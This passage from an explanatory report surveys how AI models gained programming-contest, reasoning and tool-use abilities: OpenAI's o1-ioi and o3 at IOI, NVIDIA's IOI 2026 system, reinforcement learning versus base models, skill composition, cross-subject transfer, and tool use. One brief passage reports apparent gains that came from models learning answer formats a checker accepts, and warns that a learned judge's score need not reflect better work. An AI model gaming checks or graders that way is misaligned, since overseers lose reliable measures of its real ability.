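1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote other programs to generate random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. They kept 256 inputs per subtask.
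3. They ran the 10,000 programs on those inputs and grouped together the ones whose outputs were identical. Correct programs tend to agree, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways.
4. They ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. They set the sizes of the penalties by simulating earlier IOI contests.
5. They submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and moved on once a subtask was solved.

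In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection rules added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection rules, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore already written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection rules had not picked enough of them.

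The second system was o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI gave it each problem in a single prompt, without splitting it into subtasks, and sampled 1,024 programs for each. OpenAI then submitted the 50 programs that had taken the most computation. With this simple rule, o3 scored 396 under the normal submission limit.

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a simple, slow second program and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

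For example, a problem might ask for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, the answer is 4 + 2 = 6. A brute-force program can try all 15 stretches of neighbouring numbers, but a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion, so a contest entry needs a faster method. If the two programs give the same answers on thousands of random short lists, the faster one is probably correct. This check serves much the same purpose as the test inputs in o1-ioi, but nobody had told o3 to use it for a particular problem.

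OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, the competitive programming site:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without a long chain of thought | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

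Ratings like these work roughly like chess ratings. The expected chance that a contestant with rating $R_A$ finishes ahead of one with rating $R_B$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time. The table also shows what the rules were worth. The full o1-ioi system gained 541 points over o1, and 407 of them came from selection rather than from the extra training. All these ratings are far below the 3471 that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2026.

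### Generality or more training?

Human knowledge of programming contests helped o1-ioi, but a model with more training then overtook it. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made o1-ioi's hand-built procedure unnecessary, which fits Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 is much weaker evidence that a *general* model beats a special-purpose one. Both systems were general models with reinforcement learning on code, and o3 had far more training. The o3 version that took the IOI test was also newer than the one that took the Codeforces test, and had learned from more recent data. A better experiment would apply the o1-ioi procedure to o3 as well, or give o1 and its specialised version the same total amount of training. If o3 had scored 450 with the old selection rules, the rules would still have been useful, even though o3 no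 longer needed them for gold.

OpenAI still used some rules with o3, taking 1,024 samples for each problem and choosing which 50 to submit. The two IOI scores also come from different conditions, since o1-ioi competed in the live contest and OpenAI tested o3 afterwards.

The best evidence for generality in that study comes from programming work outside contests. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, o3 did 22.8% better than o1, and OpenAI used no specialised selection procedure. The improvement therefore extended beyond contest puzzles, although fixing software is still programming. Testing whether training on other subjects had made o3 a better programmer would require ablations like those researchers have run on small models.

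### Beating the best human contestant at IOI 2026

The top systems soon used hand-built procedures again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. The researchers ran the system during the contest, with the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it was not an official entry and the organisers did not supervise the run.

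The system began with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same general model that NVIDIA used for its olympiad proofs. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned it on solutions to contest problems written by another general model, GLM-5.2. They then used a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of its five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, the procedure picks ten different ones to submit, and the model uses the scores to write better programs in the next round.

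To keep the ten programs varied, GenCorrect groups similar programs around a set of centres. If $C$ is the set of centres so far, the next one is

$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\,\big[1 - \text{sim}(c,z)\big]$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two programs are. In other words, it is the program least like its nearest existing centre. The procedure then submits the most promising program from each group. Ten copies of one idea would probably all fail on the same subtask, whereas ten different ideas give the model more information for the next round.

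For the live contest, the researchers enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them with tests that the model had written, much as o1-ioi did. These changes may not have made much difference. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score was within the normal variation. The worst run was only about three points below the best human. The live run used far more computing power than a student's laptop has, with up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips running at once.

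On the previous year's problems, a single attempt by Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 273 points. Fine-tuning on solutions from a DeepSeek model raised this to 304, and five rounds of GenCorrect raised it to 502, above the gold threshold of 438. Search with feedback therefore added much more than specialised training. The two are not fully separate, because the fine-tuning data included examples of improving an earlier solution, which is what the model does in GenCorrect.

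The value of specialised training also depended on the starting model. Fine-tuning raised a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters from 130 points to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291, ahead of the original, much larger Ultra model on single attempts. Ultra overtook it again after only one pass through a smaller set of examples. When trained on solutions from GLM-5.2, Ultra scored 59.4% of the available points on single attempts, compared with 50.7% when trained on solutions from the DeepSeek model. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%, so the specialist still scored below the general model whose solutions it was trained on.

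## Before and after post-training: skills brought out and skills added

Most of the specialist systems that did well at translation and programming in 2025 and 2026 were general models with extra post-training. That training could have made the models do reliably what they already did sometimes, or given them new abilities. A rise in score from 10% to 40% could result from either.

### What instruction tuning changed

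Like other base models, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In 2022 OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to thousands of requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to other requests. OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

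Human raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Prompting could therefore achieve part of the gain without further training.

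The extra training used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. The model also learned to follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the fine-tuning data. These results are hard to explain unless GPT-3 already had most of the relevant abilities. Scores on some reading and translation tests fell, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

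### Learning from checked answers

The case for new abilities rests mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known example, because DeepSeek applied the method directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Software puts a problem into a fixed template, which tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
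2. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem.
3. A program checks each final answer. In *DAPO* (2025), a later open system for this kind of training, an answer equivalent to the known one earns +1 and any other answer earns −1. For programming problems, the check is usually a set of tests.
4. The GRPO algorithm compares the rewards within the group to give each attempt its weight $A_i$, as described earlier.
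5. The software changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely, but only by a limited amount.

The limit in the last step comes from maximising

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a successful attempt has no further effect once it has become 20% more likely. The model then writes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

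The model gets feedback only on whether its answer was right, and is never shown a correct solution. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts. During training, the model began to write much longer reasoning and revisit its earlier steps more often. Its reasoning also mixed languages and could be hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning on examples for the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

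The method works only if the model sometimes earns a reward. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on grid-filling logic puzzles. When they rewarded only completely correct grids, training collapsed because the model almost never produced one. When they gave partial credit for each correct cell, accuracy rose to 38.6%, though the model later lost some of this gain.

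### Do base models catch up?

The main dispute is about whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model can't. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If each attempt is independent and has a 2% chance of success, pass@100 is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

In a real test, nobody knows the 2%. Researchers therefore collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

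$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and that formula underestimates pass@k on average.

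If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the scores of the base and trained models should converge as *k* grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that they do converge, and that the base model often ends up ahead. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model performed during one of their training runs on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

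| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Post-training made the model much better on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before. On AIME 2024, another post-trained Qwen model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four others. The researchers found similar patterns in programming and in math problems with diagrams, using models with up to 32 billion parameters.

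This is partly because a trained model's attempts vary less. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's word choices more random, it solved slightly more problems at large *k*, but still fewer than the base model.

A base model could also reach the right answer by luck, especially when the answer is a small whole number. To check for this, the researchers read the model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

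By contrast, a model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model at every *k* Yue and colleagues tested, so post-training can add abilities when the examples come from a stronger model. Their reinforcement learning result also covers only fairly short training runs on published models, and they left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base.

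The gains still matter. A user who can't recognise a correct proof gets little from a model that writes one in every 256 attempts. Reliability also matters more in longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Making existing skills more reliable can therefore let a model do new tasks.

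### Why training tends to stay close to the base model

Many versions of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a standard result to show the consequence. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing response $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has the probabilities

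$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time. But if it was right once in a billion attempts, it will still almost never succeed.

Li and Liu therefore distinguish training that makes accessible behaviour more likely from training that makes new behaviour accessible. A behaviour is "accessible" if the model can produce it within a realistic budget. By this definition, the training method alone doesn't show which change has occurred. Fine-tuning can create a new ability if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only bring out an existing one.

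The formula sets no firm limit on the leading models. DAPO's developers removed the penalty because they expected a reasoning model to move far from its starting point. A model also changes during training, so it may later find solutions that it could not have found at the start.

### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this possibility with skills that no model could have learned from the web. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, one removes vowels and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Applying both in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "plnttnlp".

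The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single functions until it could apply them from their names alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions, and tested it on combinations of functions that it had not combined during training.

The model solved 64% of the new two-function problems. It also solved about 30% of problems with three nested functions and 15% of those with four, although its training problems had never nested more than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no ability to solve three-function problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems did little better, reaching at most 2.6% on three-function problems.

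On easy problems, more attempts narrowed the gap between the models before and after reinforcement learning, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On problems with five nested functions, the gap widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The model's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, most came from ignoring one of the functions or misunderstanding how they fitted together. Afterwards, most came from applying a single function wrongly.

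The new skill even helped with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown but had practised combination only on strings solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with 17% without the string training. A model with the string training but without the basic steps failed completely.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing solutions more reliable. But even before reinforcement learning, the model could solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts, and it had probably seen nested functions in ordinary code. Reinforcement learning turned this occasional success into a method that worked on longer problems.

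Other studies also find that practising skills separately isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues think this was because the training didn't reward combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that there is little benefit in the other direction.

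The structure of the combination also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from their training. They learned balanced solutions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble when most of the calculation was on the right, as in $a-(b\div(c+d))$. This partly supports the theory that models can handle combinations they have never seen, though not all equally well.

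### Longer and earlier reinforcement learning

If short training runs mostly make existing skills reliable, longer ones might add new ones. In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers described ProRL, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. It improved most on tasks where the starting model was weak. But on some mathematics tests, its success rate when given many attempts stayed the same or fell, much as in Yue and colleagues' work.

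Training for longer doesn't always help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which the programming score suddenly dropped, and other cases in which progress stopped. The researchers restored progress by making the current model the new reference point for the penalty on change and clearing the optimiser's stored information about past updates. In Li and Liu's formula, each reset replaces $p_0$, so a series of resets can take a model much further from its base than a single run could.

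Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning on versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise the model's score on school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs at this early stage did not improve at all, and the 18% figure excludes them.

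Reinforcement learning on these base models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a worked solution to each problem, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the fine-tuning, because the model has already learned solutions to the same problems before reinforcement learning starts.

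That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The two studies also used different numbers of attempts, and a base model that is behind after 32 attempts might catch up after several hundred.

Pretraining data made a large difference to what reinforcement learning could achieve. On harder competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter model improved much more with reinforcement learning if its pretraining had included another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the original data scored higher, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one.

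### What the base model needs to have already

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results disagree because the base models started in different states. Qu defines three regimes based on whether a model can carry out each component skill when told which to use, and whether it ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts.

In the *amplification* regime, the model has the components and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning can make those successes common, which is what Yue and colleagues mostly saw. In the *composition-limited* regime, the model has the components but rarely or never combines them. Reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but only if the model gets some rewards. In the *acquisition-limited* regime, the model lacks at least one component and probably needs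 other training first.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. For example, F turns 72915 into 29157, and G then turns 29157 into 59157. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their single-attempt success rates before and after the reinforcement learning.

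| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

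After fine-tuning on F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned anything from reinforcement learning on combinations. Gemma had solved none of the test problems before that training, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

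This may also explain another disagreement. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended the chains of calculations a model could solve from two parts to between three and five, but only if its fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model gained nothing, even though it had the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some two-function problems before reinforcement learning, so the training could build on that ability.

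In Qu's results, occasional complete solutions seem to matter more than the ability to perform each component separately. Models fine-tuned on F and then on 300 combined examples could hardly ever perform G on its own, yet they used it correctly in some combinations and improved with reinforcement learning. Either the test of separate skills missed an ability, or the models had learned G only as part of a longer pattern. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring components improves predictions. The experiments also used tiny models and two artificial operations, whereas a real proof can have many valid routes and there is no agreed list of the skills it needs.

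In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the earlier stages of training as well. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

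Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems within the original range, whatever the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost always failed. The researchers call the 11 to 14 range the model's "edge of competence". They suggest choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves with more attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. By repeating this, a developer could extend a model's abilities a long way in small steps.

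The models also needed to have seen some of the subject matter in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues used problems with the same arithmetic but different stories, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning could not extend a model's skills to a type of story that made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, but it could when simple problems of that type made up 1%.

Mid-training, which here meant more next-token prediction on problems like those used in the reinforcement learning, also helped. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Some of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning in a finished model may therefore depend on data from mid-training.

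### Training on one subject and testing on another

If post-training strengthened only general reasoning, training a model on one subject should improve it in all the others. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code, logic puzzles or a mixture of these.

| Reinforcement learning on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
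| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% |

Puzzles and mathematics helped each other, but training on the two together cut the code score by about 23 points. The model trained on all three subjects had the highest average over all the tests, 56.6%, but scored about 12 points lower on puzzles than the model trained on puzzles alone.

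Some of this apparent transfer probably has little to do with reasoning. Training on code raised the base model's score on one of the two puzzle tests from 0.3% to 31.2%, while its score on the other fell. Most likely, the model had learned to give its answers in a format that the checking program accepted. Format also mattered for a Qwen model trained on puzzles, which scored 73.2% on a mathematics test with the template from its training but 1.8% with Qwen's usual template.

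The results also depended on the starting model. Training on code lowered the base model's scores on all three mathematics tests, but it raised two of the three scores for a version that Qwen's developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a larger base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions written by a bigger Qwen model and trained another with reinforcement learning.

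| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both methods made the model better at mathematics, but fine-tuning damaged several unrelated abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. The same difference appeared among more than 20 published models. On the planning test, both methods raised the score by more than 50 points. The model can hardly have learned that much about planning from a little mathematics, so much of the gain probably came, again, from presenting answers correctly.

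Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model practises on its own writing rather than copying another model's. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of fewer words, mostly logical ones such as "but" and "so". They also measured how far the models' internal activity had shifted, but this doesn't explain why the scores of the two models in the table were so different, because their shifts on the unrelated tasks were nearly the same (38.2 against 36.9).

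### Tasks without automatic checks

A program can check a number or run a piece of code, but it can't easily evaluate a business plan or much of the other work that people want from AI. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems also made models better at such work, developers would need much less human feedback.

The evidence so far is thin. In Huan and colleagues' study, mathematics training raised the average score on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, published in June 2026, reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on six general tests about the same, while fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points. Only the first result suggests some benefit. The models also differed greatly in size, with 14 billion and 1 billion parameters.

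Both studies used tests that software can score, such as questions about a passage or instructions with exact requirements, so they provide little evidence about work such as advising a client or writing a long report. Developers can train for such work directly with a learned judge, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's reward model. But a higher score from the judge doesn't by itself show that the work has improved, so people have to check that separately.

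## With and without tools

Unlike post-training, a tool doesn't change a model's parameters. It gives the model new text to read, so in principle its value is easy to measure by running the same model with and without it, though few published comparisons differ only in the tool.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks for 48,271,093 × 7,650,418, and the model has access to a program that runs Python code.

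1. The scaffold puts a description of the tool in the context, along with the format for requests.
2. The model predicts tokens as usual. Instead of an answer, it writes a request in that format: `print(48271093 * 7650418)`.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, pauses the model and passes the code to Python.
4. Python computes the product, and the scaffold adds the output, `369294038766874`, to the context.
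5. The model continues from there and tells the user that the answer is 369,294,038,766,874.

Without the tool, the school method takes 56 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying, and one slip makes the answer wrong. To use the tool, the network only has to copy the two numbers correctly into a request. It then processes the output like any other text.

In *Toolformer* (2023), a model with 6.7 billion parameters learned to call external tools with very little human help. The developers had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. After fine-tuning on this text, the model chose when to use a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, and clearly outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on several tasks.

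Models now learn most of their tool use in post-training, but pretraining can prepare them for it. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) found that a model used tools better when its pretraining data included more Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine explanations, code and its output. Notebooks resemble records of tool calls, so they may help with tool use much as bilingual text that happens to be in the training data helps with translation.

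### Limited computation per token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before producing a token, however hard the question. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much written reasoning adds to what a transformer can compute.

For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, 1,000 times. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of layers of simple operations can solve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, tracking the ball through ever longer sequences of swaps is outside that class. But the task is easy if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, because each step then depends only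 on the last position and the next swap.

For an input of length $n$ and $t(n)$ tokens of reasoning, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that much reasoning. The left term is the set that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right term is the set it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ units of memory.

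The problems a model can solve depend heavily on how many reasoning tokens it can generate. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve the cup problem and others like it. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on reasoning can simulate any Turing machine.

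The proof that reasoning adds power assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard transformer design. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The limit on immediate answers applies to inputs of unlimited length, so a network with enough layers could track the ball through any fixed number of swaps.

### What programs and outside memory add

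Even if written reasoning is enough for any problem that a computer can solve efficiently, a model may still need tools, partly because writing out every step can take far more tokens than writing a program. Lin and Xu (2025) point out in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas checking them one by one in text takes at least ten million. They prove that, whatever the token limit, some problems are large enough that a model can carry out a given method only by writing code.

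The theorem is about methods, so a text-only model may still be able to solve the problem another way. For example, a model can add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead of a loop. The theorem also doesn't account for how long the program takes to run.

Lin and Xu also consider tasks where the model needs a value that it can't work out. If a tool returns a random string of $m$ bits, a model without the tool can only guess it, with a $2^{-m}$ chance of being right. Their proof assumes that nothing in the model's context or parameters contains information about the string. This morning's share prices are a similar case, since a model can't work them out by reasoning.

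Tools can also supply memory. State space models, an alternative to transformers, have a memory of fixed size, so they need less compute on long texts. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) proved that these models eventually fail at tasks like addition as the numbers get longer, even with unlimited written reasoning. A memory of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ possible states, and when the numbers are long enough, there are more possible answers than states. Repeated tool calls remove this limit by letting the model read and write external memory, but a single call does not.

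They trained one such model, Mamba, to add numbers of up to five digits, using a tool that reads one digit at a time. It could then add 1,000-digit numbers. But the training examples demonstrated every step of the procedure, and the theorem also assumes examples designed for the task. The limit also doesn't apply to transformers, because their memory grows with the text.

How the outside memory is organised matters too. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats an agent's context as a single page, so the agent can read only one page at a time. An agent looking for an entry among a million unsorted pages might have to read them all, but with an index that narrows the search by a factor of 100 at each step, it needs about three reads.

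### Facts in the parameters and facts in a database

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared memorising facts with looking them up. A model with $P$ parameters that each store $b$ bits has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. If it has to be able to memorise any possible set of facts about $N$ people, it needs a different setting for each set, which means that

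$$P \geq \frac{N}{b} \sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

where $|V_a|$ is the number of possible values for attribute $a$, such as birthplace.

The artificial biographies that Houliston and colleagues used had 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so the four facts about each person held about 31 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, each person would take up about 16 parameters, or four per fact, but Houliston's small transformers needed about eight for each extra fact.

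A model that looks up facts in a database doesn't need more parameters when the database covers more people. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers is enough, because it only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a database query, and copy the result into the answer. The models they trained to do this still memorised the answers at first. Once the training data had more than about 1,000 facts, the models learned the general procedure, which also worked on databases they had not seen.

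The limit on memorising assumes that the facts are unrelated. When the researchers gave members of a family the same birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the facts. The result for lookup assumes that the database is complete and correct and that questions have fixed wording, neither of which is guaranteed with a search engine.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 250 gigabytes, far more than the text of English Wikipedia. So the largest models are probably limited less by capacity than by their training data, which doesn't include yesterday's news or the user's email.

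Adding facts to a finished model can also damage its other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters to memorise up to 50,000 facts. The models' scores fell on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and the smaller models' scores fell most. Teaching the models to use the database instead took fewer than 20 training steps, given enough examples, and left their scores almost unchanged. However, every answer then takes an extra call.

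*Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an agent that has to reach a target. Training past experience into the agent's parameters barely changed its success rate. Letting it retrieve that experience, with the parameters unchanged, raised the rate by 34 percentage points. The researchers had not planned that comparison. The one they had planned, in which the parameters also differed, showed a gain of 23 points.

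### Mathematics with a code runner

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning to use Python on mathematics problems, then compared it with the original model working in text alone. The comparison used the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems that software can mark.

| Attempts | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with Python |
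|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Python's advantage on Omni-MATH hardly shrank as the number of attempts grew. After 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems had been solved only with Python and 1.8% only in text. On AIME, the remaining ten-point gap comes from just three problems.

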